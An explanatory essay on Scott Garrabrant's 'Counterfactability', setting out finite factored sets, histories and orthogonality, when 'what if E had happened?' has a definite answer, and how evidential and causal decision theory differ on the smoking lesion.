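# Scott Garrabrant's "Counterfactability" and counterfactuals in finite factored sets

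## What is a finite factored set, and why does it need an account of counterfactuals?

"Counterfactability" is an essay by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who developed its ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Garrabrant wants to know for which events E the question "what would have happened if E had happened?" has a definite answer. He works with finite factored sets, a framework he created that describes possible worlds as combinations of independent factors.

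"Counterfactability" appeared on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 7 November 2022, according to GreaterWrong's index of *Finite Factored Sets* posts. Garrabrant had written it about a year earlier. He called it more speculative than his main series on the framework, left out some proofs, and expected to regret some of the definitions.

### Pearl's graphs and where their variables come from

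The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known formal treatment of "what if" questions. A modeller lists some variables and draws arrows from causes to their direct effects, without loops. Each variable's value depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and possibly on chance. Suppose low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. Seeing a low reading makes a storm more likely because it is evidence of low pressure, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't. Pearl's do-operator represents this push as do(reading = low), which deletes the arrow from pressure to barometer, fixes the reading at "low", and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. So P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm | do(reading = low)), which equals the ordinary probability of a storm.

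The operator works on any variable in the graph, but somebody has to choose the variables first. In *Finite Factored Sets*, MIRI's transcript of a May 2021 talk, Garrabrant calls Pearl's theory the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein, but objects that the phrase "given a collection of variables" hides a lot of the work. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from a bad list of variables. Ideally, the doctor could also question the list.

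Admitting every variable that anyone could define on the set of possibilities does not solve the problem within Pearl's approach, as Garrabrant (2021) explains in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. Many of the variables would then be functions of one another, as "is it freezing?" is a function of the temperature, and Pearl's basic methods for inferring causes from statistics do not work when variables are related deterministically. *Factored space models* (2024), a later development of the same framework, has the same motivation and points out that deterministic relations appear as soon as one describes a system at two levels of abstraction.

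Garrabrant cares about this because of agents. A chess player predicts what a move will lead to and chooses based on that prediction. The move then has its real consequences. If the prediction is a rough copy of the consequences, someone drawing a causal graph might draw arrows from the consequences to the prediction, from the prediction to the move, and from the move back to the consequences. These arrows form a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a June 2021 episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Garrabrant traced such loops to confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a player's guesses can be wrong, so a prediction is not strictly a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that people reason with simplified models, and that two calculators doing the same sum are effectively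 deterministically related in any model coarse enough to be useful.

He also gave a more philosophical reason, "variable non-realism". If X and X′ always carry the same information, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on. But to draw a graph, we have to choose whether the arrow to the third variable starts at X or X′.

### Worlds, partitions and factors

A model with three switches can show how the framework works. Each switch is on (1) or off (0), so there are eight possible worlds. Each world is a string of three digits, one per switch, so in world 101, switches 1 and 3 are on and switch 2 is off. S is the set of all eight worlds, and an event is a subset of S. For example, the event "switch 1 is on" is the set {100, 101, 110, 111}.

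A *partition* of S divides it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together cover S. Partitions play the role of variables, and their parts are the values. One can also read a partition as a question and its parts as the possible answers. "Is switch 1 on?" divides the eight worlds into two parts of four, while "how many switches are on?" divides them into four parts, containing one, three, three and one worlds. Every question one could ask about the switches is a partition of S, including questions whose answers follow from the answers to others, so nobody has to select a list of questions.

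A *factorization* of S is a set B of partitions of S, each with more than one part, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. The members of B are the *factors*, and a finite set S together with a factorization B is a *finite factored set*. In the model, B consists of the three questions "is switch 1 on?", "is switch 2 on?" and "is switch 3 on?", or factors 1, 2 and 3 for short. Any three answers fit exactly one world. The first two questions alone would not form a factorization, because their answers always leave two worlds possible. Replacing factor 3 with "is switch 1 or switch 2 on?" would also fail, because no world combines "switch 1 is on" with "neither is on".

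Other factorizations of the same eight worlds exist; Garrabrant counts 1,681. One of them keeps factors 1 and 3 and replaces factor 2 by "do switches 1 and 2 match?". The answers "switch 1 on, matching, switch 3 off" pick out 110, and every other combination works equally well. In this factored set the match is basic, and the state of switch 2 is something that one computes from it. A factorization is therefore a substantive claim about which variables are primitive. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggested thinking of factors as independent sources of randomness. If a variable Y depends partly on an earlier variable X, then Y is not itself a factor; the factor is whatever extra chance goes into Y once X has its value. (This is also the key to translating one of Pearl's graphs into a factored set.)

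### Changing some factors and keeping the rest

Because every combination of factor values is a world, one can always build a world by taking some values from one world and the rest from another. The operation that does so is the *chimera function*, after the mythical beast assembled from parts of several animals. For a set C of factors and two worlds s and t,

χ_C(s, t) = the world that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others.

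If s = 110 and t = 001, then C = {1} gives 101, which has the first digit of s and the last two of t. C = {1, 2} gives 111. If C contains all three factors, the result is s, and if C is empty, the result is t.

Garrabrant describes the operation as a "counterfactual surgery" that starts with the world t and changes the factors in C to the values they have in s. It does to factors roughly what the do-operator does to the variables in a graph.

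### History, time and orthogonality

The central definition is the *history* of a partition X, written h(X), which is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of X a world lies in. The history of an event E is the history of the partition {E, not-E}.

The event "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" has history {1, 2}. Factor 1 alone does not settle whether the event happens, because when switch 1 is off the answer depends on switch 2. Factor 2 alone fails for the same reason. The two together always suffice, and switch 3 never matters. If switch 1 is on, factor 1 is enough, but the history is still {1, 2} because it must settle the event in every world.

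| Partition | History |
|---|---|
| Is switch 1 on? | {1} |
| Is switch 1 or switch 2 on? | {1, 2} |
| Do switches 1 and 2 match? | {1, 2} |
| How many switches are on? | {1, 2, 3} |
| The partition with S as its only part | { } |

With finitely many factors, a smallest set that settles X always exists, because if two sets C and D each settle X, so does their overlap. The chimera function can be used to prove this. Let s and t be worlds that agree on the factors common to C and D, and let u = χ_D(s, t), the world that matches s on D and t on all other factors. Since u matches s on all of D, it lies in the same part of X as s. It also matches t on all of C, because s and t agree on any factors of C that are in D. So u also lies in the same part as t, which means s and t lie in the same part. With infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set. For example, given an endless row of switches,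 one can tell whether only finitely many are on by looking at the row from any point onwards, but no switch belongs to all of these stretches. This is one reason Garrabrant keeps the sets finite.

Finite factored sets define time by comparing histories. X is *no later than* Y when h(X) is a subset of h(Y). "Is switch 1 on?" is no later than "is switch 1 or switch 2 on?", because {1} is a subset of {1, 2}. The second question and "do switches 1 and 2 match?" have the same history, so each is no later than the other. Switches 1 and 3 have no temporal order, because neither history contains the other. In the talk, Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of physics (the regions from which a signal could have reached a given point), since an earlier point's light cone lies inside that of any point the earlier one can influence.

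Whatever settles a detailed question also settles any coarser version of it, so a coarse description is never later than a finer description of the same thing. Garrabrant hopes this will resolve the chess player's loop, though he is speculating. The player's rough model of the consequences could come before the move, and the consequences in full detail could come after it.

Two partitions are *orthogonal* when their histories have no factor in common. "Switch 1 or switch 2 is on" has history {1, 2} and "switch 3 is on" has history {3}, so they are orthogonal, and changing one by surgery on its factors leaves the other unchanged. Orthogonality is stricter than compatibility. "Is switch 1 on?" and "do switches 1 and 2 match?" are compatible, meaning all four pairs of answers occur in some world. But their histories, {1} and {1, 2}, share factor 1, so they are not orthogonal, and flipping switch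 1 changes both answers.

### History within an event

The one difficult idea in the framework is how histories change when one learns that an event has occurred. Let E be the event that switch 1 or switch 2 is on, which contains the six worlds other than 000 and 001. Switches 1 and 2 are orthogonal before anyone learns E, but afterwards they are connected, because if one is off, the other must be on.

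Suppose the switches are fair coin flips. The probability that switch 1 is on is 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 given E. If we also learn that switch 2 is off, the probability becomes 1. If we instead learn that switch 2 is on, it returns to 1/2. This is a well-known pattern in statistics, in which two independent causes become dependent once we learn of their common effect.

A definition that only asked which factors settle the answer would miss this. Within E, factor 1 still settles whether switch 1 is on, so the history would still be {1}. Garrabrant therefore adds a requirement about mixing worlds. The history of X within E, written h(X|E), is the smallest set C of factors such that

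- for worlds in E, the values of the factors in C settle which part of X the world lies in, and
- whenever s and t are both in E, the mixture χ_C(s, t) is in E as well.

For switch 1, C = {1} fails. The worlds 010 and 100 are both in E, but combining switch 1 from 010 with switches 2 and 3 from 100 gives 000, which is outside E. Within E, factor 1 cannot vary independently of factor 2, and the definition does not allow a history to contain one without the other. Adding only factor 3 does not help, because the same two worlds still combine into 000. C = {1, 2} works because switches 1 and 2 then come from the same world of E, so at least one of them is on in the mixture. The history of switch 1 within E is therefore {1, 2}.

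By the same reasoning, the history of switch 2 within E is {1, 2}. The history of switch 3 is still {3}, because swapping the third digits of two worlds in E always gives worlds in E.

Two partitions are *orthogonal given E* when their histories within E share no factor. Switches 1 and 3 are orthogonal given E, but switches 1 and 2 are not, although they were orthogonal before conditioning on E. Conditioning on an event can also shrink a history. The history of "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" is {1, 2}. It shrinks to {2} given that switch 1 is off, and to the empty set given that switch 1 is on, because the answer is then certain.

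The definition extends from events to variables. X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z when they are orthogonal given each part of Z.

### The link to probability

Nothing in these definitions mentions probability. The connection is what Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. It concerns the probability distributions that make the factors independent, so that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. In the model, this means that the switches may have any biases but may not influence one another. By the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution P,

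P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

for all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence. Garrabrant uses the theorem to infer from statistical data which variables come before which.

Two variables can be independent under one probability distribution without being orthogonal. For example, if switch 2 is set by a fair coin flip, whether switch 1 is on is independent of whether the two switches match. If switch 2 is instead on with probability 0.9, this independence disappears, because the switches match with probability 0.9 when switch 1 is on and 0.1 when it is off. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that such coincidences are a weakness of his theory, one he thinks Pearl's theory shares. A reasoner who knows nothing about a coin may well assign heads a probability of exactly one half, and will then see independence that the underlying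 structure does not explain.

### What the framework lacks

A factored set has no arrows to cut, so it has no direct counterpart to the do-operator. In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked what the equivalent would be, in a post listed on GreaterWrong. Chimera functions are part of an answer, because they can set any factor or group of factors to chosen values. However, most events do not specify values for their factors.

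If we start in world 000 and suppose that switch 1 or switch 2 had been on, the surgery requires a value for each of the two switches. Three pairs of values would make the supposition true, and they lead to worlds 100, 010 and 110. If we start instead in world 111 and suppose that both switches had been off, only one pair of values fits, and it leads to world 001.

The ambiguity in the first case matters if we want to know about switch 1, but not if we care only about switch 3, which is in the same position in all three worlds. Garrabrant sketched a proposal based on this idea in the 2021 paper and returned to it in "Counterfactability". Under this proposal, the counterfactual is well defined when, given the event, everything in the event's history is irrelevant to the features of the world we care about.

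## When does "what if this had happened?" have a definite answer?

To make the proposal exact, Garrabrant represents "the features of the world we care about" as a partition W of the set of worlds. Two worlds belong to the same part of W if they are alike in every respect we care about. If we care only about switch 3, W has two parts, and if we care about everything, each world is its own part.

### The 2022 definition

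Let E be an event that happens in some worlds but not in all of them. In "Counterfactability", E is *counterfactable relative to W* if

every partition X that is no later than {E, not-E} is orthogonal to W given E.

The partitions no later than {E, not-E} are the questions that one can answer from the factors in E's history alone, so they include every question about how E came to happen. For E to be counterfactable, none of these questions can have any bearing on W once we know E happened. Statisticians would say that E "screens off" its history from W. In the barometer example, the air pressure screens off the reading from the storm, because someone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the reading.

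For such events, Garrabrant defines a function do(E, W), which takes the actual world s and returns a part of W:

do(E, W)(s) = the part of W that contains χ_H(e, s), where e is any world in E.

To find the answer, we start with the actual world s, pick any world e in which E happens, and change the factors in H to their values in e. We leave all other factors alone. The answer is the part of W that contains the new world. E happens in the new world because that world matches e on H, and the factors in H determine whether E happens. Anything orthogonal to E stays as it was. If E already happens in the actual world, we can choose e = s, so the answer is the part of W that contains s.

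The formula allows any choice of e, so it defines a function only if every choice leads to the same part of W. Otherwise, "what would have happened if E had happened?" would have more than one answer.

### The switches again

Take the world 001 and suppose again that switch 1 or switch 2 had been on. The function can copy any of three pairs of states, and the answer depends on W.

| Switches 1 and 2 become | New world | If W records the event and switch 3 | If W records switch 1 |
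|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 101 | event happens, switch 3 on | on |
| off, on | 011 | event happens, switch 3 on | off |
| on, on | 111 | event happens, switch 3 on | on |

The question has one answer for the first W and two for the second. The definition gives the same results because, within the event, the history of the first W is {3}, which does not overlap {1, 2}, and the history of the second is {1, 2}.

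Changing as few switches as possible would not remove the ambiguity. It would rule out 111 but leave 101 and 011, which differ in switch 1.

An event is counterfactable only if the question has a definite answer from every starting world. Suppose W records only whether switches 1 and 3 are both on. From 000, all three choices give "no" because switch 3 stays off. From 001, choosing 101 gives "yes" but choosing 011 gives "no". The event is therefore not counterfactable relative to this W, although the question has a definite answer in half of the worlds.

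### Why the choice of e does not matter

The idea of the proof is that E restricts only the factors in H, and that within E, W does not vary with those factors. Copying different values into H therefore cannot change the answer.

Let E be counterfactable relative to W, and take two worlds e₀ and e₁ in E. Let s₀ and s₁ be the worlds we get by copying the H-values of e₀ and e₁, respectively, into s. We need to show that s₀ and s₁ lie in the same part of W.

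1. Both s₀ and s₁ are in E, and both match s outside H. If they differ on a factor b, then b is in H.
2. Such a factor b belongs to its own history within E. To see this, suppose that some set C without b met the two requirements for that history. Mix s₀ and s₁, taking the factors in C from s₀ and the rest from s₁. By the second requirement the mixture is in E. By the first it has the same value of b as s₀, because it matches s₀ on C. But it took its value of b from s₁, which is different.
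3. Since b is in H, the partition b is no later than {E, not-E}. Counterfactability therefore makes b orthogonal to W given E, so their histories within E share no factor. By step 2, b is not in the history of W within E.
4. So s₀ and s₁ agree on every factor in the history of W within E. Those factors settle which part of W a world in E lies in, and s₀ and s₁ lie in the same part.

Garrabrant proves only this direction, but the converse also holds. Suppose that, from every starting world, the answer is the same for every choice of e. Take two worlds s and t in E that agree on all factors outside H. Starting from s, copying the H-values of s gives s, and copying those of t gives t. By assumption, both results lie in the same part of W. So within E, the factors outside H determine W.

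They also meet the mixing requirement. If we take the factors in H from one world of E and the remaining factors from another, the mixture is in E, because H alone decides whether E happens. (*Factored space models* describes this property by saying that H "disintegrates" E.) The history of W within E therefore contains no factor in H. For any partition X no later than {E, not-E}, the factors in H settle X and also meet the mixing requirement, so the history of X within E contains only factors in H. The two histories are disjoint, so E is counterfactable relative to W.

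An event is thus counterfactable exactly when Garrabrant's recipe gives one answer from every world. Someone who thinks this condition misclassifies a particular event has to dispute the recipe or the choice of factors.

### When every detail matters

The strictest case is the W that distinguishes every world. The recipe must then produce the same world whichever e we choose, which happens only if all the worlds in E have the same values on H. Such an E fixes the values of certain factors and imposes no other condition. Mathematicians call this a *cylinder event*. "Switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off" is one, while "exactly one switch is on" and "switches 1 and 2 match" are not. Garrabrant states, without a separate proof, that the counterfactable events relative to the finest W are exactly the cylinder events. Any other W ignores some distinctions between worlds, so cylinder events are counterfactable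 relative to every W.

Few events are this simple. In the model with three switches, a cylinder event can require each switch to be on or off, or leave it free, which makes 27 combinations. The combination that leaves all three free happens in every world, so cylinder events make up only 26 of the 254 events that happen in some worlds but not all. With four switches, the count is 80 out of 65,534. Most counterfactual questions therefore have a definite answer only if we ignore something about the world.

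The list depends on the factorization. Suppose the factors are switch 1, switch 3 and whether switches 1 and 2 match. "Switches 1 and 2 match" is now a cylinder event, but "switch 2 is on" is not, because it can happen either with switch 1 on and a match or with switch 1 off and no match. From 000, "what if switch 2 had been on?" leads to 110 or 010.

In his 2021 paper, Garrabrant considers a similar pair of descriptions, adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour chosen independently. "Bleen" means "blue and 0, or green and 1". Garrabrant wants to say that colour and number are better concepts than bleen, and that factorizations help explain why, since colour and number are primitive and bleen is derived. Counterfactability adds a practical difference. If the symbol is a green 0, "what if it had been blue?" has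 one answer, a blue 0, while "what if it had been bleen?" could mean a blue 0 or a green 1.

### The 2021 version and one-sided events

Garrabrant had already defined counterfactability in the 2021 paper, but for partitions instead of events. A partition X is counterfactable outright if the part of X that a world lies in determines the value of every factor in X's history. Such a partition sorts worlds by the values of some group of factors. The eight worlds of the switch model have 4,140 partitions, and only eight qualify, one for each group of switches (including the empty group).

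The paper also defines a weaker, relative version. X is counterfactable relative to W if the partition given by the values of all the factors in X's history is orthogonal to W given X. This must hold for every part of X, so for a two-part partition {E, not-E}, both E and not-E must be counterfactable relative to W in the 2022 sense.

An event can be counterfactable even when its negation is not. "Neither switch 1 nor switch 2 is on" is a cylinder event, since it fixes both switches, so it is counterfactable relative to any W. Its negation, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", is not counterfactable if W records switch 1. Under the 2021 definition, the partition made up of these two events is not counterfactable relative to that W, even though the first event is. The 2022 definition lets us accept the first event and reject its negation.

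This one-sidedness is normal. The negation of a cylinder event is also a cylinder event only if the original event fixes a single factor with exactly two values, as six of the 26 cylinder events in the switch model do. The same asymmetry appears in ordinary questions. "What if nobody had come to the meeting?" is fairly clear, but "what if somebody had come?" is hard to answer without knowing who.

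### Native resolution

Garrabrant argues that events which are not counterfactable lack detail. He sometimes knows how to suppose "I do X" and how to suppose "I do Y", but is confused by "I do X or I do Y", because the disjunction merges situations that differ in ways that matter. He says that such events are not at their "native resolution", by analogy with a monitor. When an image has fewer pixels than the screen, there is generally no single best way to display it unless the screen's resolution is an exact multiple of the image's.

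In the analogy, exact division corresponds to dropping a whole factor. Suppose we begin with "switches 1 and 2 are both on". Dropping switch 2 leaves "switch 1 is on", which is less detailed but still a cylinder event, with a smaller history. Weakening the description to "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" also loses detail, but it drops neither factor, so the history is still {1, 2}. The event also no longer determines how to set either switch.

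Every event is a union of single worlds, and every single world is a cylinder event, so being a union of counterfactable events doesn't by itself show that an event lacks detail. Garrabrant means unions whose member events are no later than the union itself. "Switch 1 or switch 2 is on" divides into three events that each specify switches 1 and 2 and leave switch 3 alone. Dividing it into six single worlds would also specify switch 3. If we then took the question, asked in world 001, to mean 100, we would turn switch 3 off for no reason.

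More detail does not always help, and adding detail from outside an event's history can stop the event from being counterfactable. Let W record only switch 3. "Switch 1 or switch 2 is on" is counterfactable relative to this W. "Exactly two switches are on" implies that event and is more specific, but it is not counterfactable, because it can happen with switch 3 on or off. Detail from within the history does not cause this problem. If E is counterfactable relative to W, and E′ is a more specific event no later than E, then supposing E′ also leads to a world in E that matches the actual one outside H. W does not vary with H inside E, so E′ is also counterfactable and gives the same answer as E.

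Garrabrant does not think agents can avoid the problem by always describing their actions in full. He calls it "the curse of embedded agency", meaning that it affects agents who are part of the world they reason about.

### Total cholesterol

Researchers in causal inference had already described a similar difficulty, though Garrabrant's essay does not mention their work. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments that aim for the same total cholesterol level have different results.

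In the example, HDL and LDL can each be low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume for the two kinds, about 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower that to 10% or raise it to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation "ambiguous" and consider reporting the whole range, assigning probabilities to the different ways of setting the total, or answering "can't tell". Reporting one of the possible values as *the* effect would be misleading, but a randomized trial would produce just such a report, since nothing in its results would show that they depended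 on how the experimenters changed the total.

If we treat HDL and LDL as factors, "total cholesterol is medium" resembles "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" because it can happen in several ways that differ in something we care about. "Low" and "high" each fix both factors, so they are cylinder events. The 2022 definition can therefore reject only "medium", whereas the 2021 definition would reject the whole variable.

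The comparison also extends to the role of W. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on the total and is 0.3 for both ways of reaching medium, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect on that disease still depends on how the total became medium. Spirtes and Scheines conclude that a manipulation may have determinate effects on some variables and not on others.

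Spirtes and Scheines, however, compare probabilities, while Garrabrant compares individual worlds. For "total cholesterol is medium" to be counterfactable relative to heart disease, each person would need to have the same outcome whichever way their total cholesterol came to be medium. It isn't enough for 30% of people to fall ill either way, because they may not be the same people.

The cholesterol problem has also come up in real research. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that some dietary experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found that it increased it. They blame the choice of variable, because no causal model that replaces HDL and LDL with total cholesterol can agree with the detailed model about the effects of every diet.

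In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) discuss a general form of this requirement, the "abstract invariance condition", which allows a simplified model to merge two values only if they have the same downstream effects. It must hold for every setting of the model's background variables, so it is a comparison of worlds, like Garrabrant's. But it applies to all values of all variables at once rather than to a single event. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume the condition when they simplify a model, although they can rarely check it and it often fails.

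In Xia and Bareinboim's main example, an analyst sorts three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". Customers have a 0.9 chance of getting a claim approved on one of the two cheap plans and a 0.1 chance on the other, so the effect of giving someone "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim keep the category and interpret the intervention as a random choice between the two cheap plans. This gives a definite probability of approval, but that probability depends on how often each plan is chosen, which the word "cheap" does not specify.

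## How do evidential and causal decision theory fill in a vague action?

To choose between options, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took each one. But an action described in ordinary terms can usually happen in several ways that differ in something the agent cares about, so it is not counterfactable. Since do(E, W) answers the question for counterfactable events, Garrabrant proposes replacing a vague event E with a more specific event E′ that lies inside E, is counterfactable relative to W, and is no later than E. We then take do(E′, W) as the answer for E. Under this proposal, people who disagree about the counterfactual are disagreeing about which E′ the question refers to.

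Without the requirement that E′ be no later than E, the proposal would be trivial. Any single world in E is counterfactable, so we could get any answer we liked by picking a world in E where it holds. The requirement restricts E′ to the factors in H, the history of E, so everything orthogonal to E stays as it actually is. A suitable E′ always exists, because we can pick any world in E and fix all the factors in H to their values in that world. The result is a cylinder event inside E, since the factors in H determine whether E happens.

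Garrabrant shows that the two best-known theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), both fit this pattern. EDT judges an act by conditioning on it, as one would on a piece of news, while CDT judges it by intervening to bring it about. EDT needs a probability distribution and CDT needs a causal graph, neither of which a factored set alone supplies.

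### A factored set for the smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a standard example in which the two theories disagree. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. The causal graph has one arrow from lesion to smoking and another from lesion to cancer.

Garrabrant turns such a graph into a factored set by creating one factor for each node. The factor's values are the node's possible *response rules*, each of which gives the node a state for every combination of its parents' states. The lesion has no parents, so its factor has two values, present and absent. Smoking has one parent with two states, so it has four rules: always smoke, never smoke, smoke only with the lesion, and smoke only without it. Cancer also has four rules. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 worlds, and in each we can work out the state of every node by following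 the arrows.

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that the smoking rules have these probabilities:

| Response rule for smoking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 |
| Never | 0.1 |
| Only with the lesion | 0.7 |
| Only without the lesion | 0.1 |

The chance of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. The factors are independent, as the framework requires, but smoking is correlated with the lesion because whether a person smokes depends on both their rule and whether they have the lesion.

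*Factored space models* uses a finer construction, in which "would this person smoke with the lesion?" and "would this person smoke without it?" are separate factors. The paper proves that one node is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly earlier in the factored set, and that Pearl's graphical test for conditional independence matches orthogonality. The finer construction makes the two answers independent, so the rule "only with the lesion" would have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 0.7. The calculations below would not change, since they depend only on the probability of smoking with the lesion and the probability of smoking without it.

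### The evidential rule

"This person smokes" has a history of two factors, the lesion and the smoking rule. Four combinations of their values make it true.

| Lesion | Smoking rule | Probability | Probability given smoking | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | always | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| present | only with the lesion | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| absent | always | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
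| absent | only without the lesion | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The event is not counterfactable if W records cancer, because the risk differs between the rows. Garrabrant's evidential rule picks one of the rows at random. In general, it divides E into events that each fix every factor in H and draws one of them, E′, with probability P(E′ | E). He assumes every world has positive probability.

If a person smokes, the draw gives them the lesion with probability 0.8, so their risk of cancer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they don't smoke, the probability of the lesion is 0.2, and the same calculation gives a cancer risk of 0.26.

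These are the ordinary conditional probabilities, and the same holds in general. If we draw a starting world from P and apply the rule, the factors in H get the distribution they have given E. The factors outside H keep their original distribution, which is also their distribution given E because they are independent of everything in H.

As Garrabrant acknowledges, starting from a particular world is foreign to EDT, which doesn't normally involve interventions. Suppose a smoker doesn't have the lesion, and we ask what would have happened if this person had smoked. We would expect the answer to be whatever actually happened, and do(E, W) gives that answer when E is counterfactable and has occurred. Oddly, the evidential rule instead gives this smoker the lesion with probability 0.8, because it ignores the starting values of the factors in H.

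### The causal rule and the missing do-operator

The causal rule always selects the same E′, "this person's rule is to smoke always". In general, if E assigns states to some nodes, E′ gives each of those nodes the constant rule that produces its assigned state whatever its parents' states are. E′ lies inside E, since nodes with these rules have their assigned states. It is also no later than E. In a world in E where all the rules are constant, changing any one of these nodes' rules to produce a different state would stop E from happening, so the factor for each of these nodes belongs to the history of E.

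For smoking, the history of E′ contains one factor. The surgery doesn't change the lesion or the cancer rule, so the risk of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether the person smokes or not. If the person already smokes, the surgery may change the response rule, but all three nodes keep their actual states.

This construction also answers van Merwijk's question about the do-operator. A 2022 forum reply had argued that factored sets cannot have one, because intervening requires causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones. Take a non-smoker without the lesion whose rule is to smoke only with it. Making this person smoke breaks that rule, but S also contains a world with no lesion, the same cancer rule, and "always" as the smoking rule. The surgery leads to that world. An intervention that would break a mechanism in Pearl's graph changes the value of a factor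 here. Garrabrant had already told Filan that one can view a factored set as "a theory of intervention".

The reply is still right about factored sets that lack the relevant worlds. Suppose we add a lamp to the three-switch model and define it as lit exactly when at least one switch is on. No world in S has the lamp lit and all the switches off, so we cannot light the lamp without turning on a switch. To represent lighting it with all the switches off, we would have to add worlds with different wiring.

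The causal rule also brings back the problem Garrabrant set out to avoid, because somebody must choose the variables and draw the graph before the rule can select an E′.

### What the two theories recommend

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 0.9 for avoiding cancer and another 0.1 for smoking.

| Action | Expected utility under EDT | Expected utility under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 = 0.334 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 |
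| Abstain | 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. The usual objection to EDT is that abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, gives a similar example in which patients who choose by conditioning would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

In Garrabrant's terms, EDT's mistake here is to fill in too much. "This person smokes" doesn't specify whether the person has the lesion. EDT fills in the lesion as well as the smoking rule, although the agent can't choose whether to have a lesion. CDT fills in only the smoking rule.

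### Why the theories agree about counterfactable actions

If every available action is counterfactable, the choice of E′ makes no difference. When E is counterfactable relative to W, any more specific event no later than E gives the same answer as E, because W does not vary with the factors in H inside E. This holds for every E′ that the evidential rule might draw at random, and for the causal rule's E′ wherever that rule applies. Both rules therefore agree with do(E, W) in each world, not only on average. If W records everything that affects the agent's utility, EDT, CDT and a third theory that uses do(E, W) directly all rank the actions in the same way. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that counterfactability is a strong condition.

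The two theories agree if we change the example so that the lesion has no effect on cancer and everyone has a 0.5 chance of getting cancer. Let W record smoking and cancer. Smoking and abstaining are now both counterfactable, even though neither is a cylinder event. The evidential rule still sometimes changes the lesion and the causal rule never does, but nothing in W depends on the lesion, so both theories give smoking an expected utility of 0.55 and abstaining 0.45.

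The theories can recommend the same action even when that action is not counterfactable. In the original example, suppose avoiding cancer is worth 0.6 and smoking 0.4. Under EDT, the expected utility is 0.556 for smoking and 0.444 for not smoking. Under CDT, it is 0.7 and 0.3. The theories still give different cancer risks, but the difference is too small to change the decision.

The result is narrower than the phrase "CDT equals EDT" suggests. Garrabrant defines the causal rule only for events that assign states to nodes, so it doesn't cover "this person smokes or has the lesion". (His formula for the CDT choice mistakenly uses EC, his symbol for evidential counterfactuals, instead of CC, his symbol for causal ones.) His agents also make no observations. They choose *updatelessly*, meaning they pick a whole policy using the beliefs they had before learning anything.

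In his 2021 paper, Garrabrant suggested two conditions under which an agent may treat an event as observed. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the event and, given that the event does not happen, also orthogonal to W. The agent can then safely assume that the event has happened, because its choice does not affect whether the event happens or, if it does not happen, anything the agent cares about. The second condition fails in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent who sees tails cannot ignore the heads case, because its policy of paying or refusing also determines whether it receives money on heads.

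### Why Garrabrant rejects both rules

Garrabrant presents the two rules to show that they fit his pattern, but he thinks both are wrong. He illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players have similar minds, part of one player's reasoning also takes place in the other, and the rest is private. Garrabrant thinks the right E′ depends on how much of the decision comes from each part, and that neither CDT nor EDT settles this.

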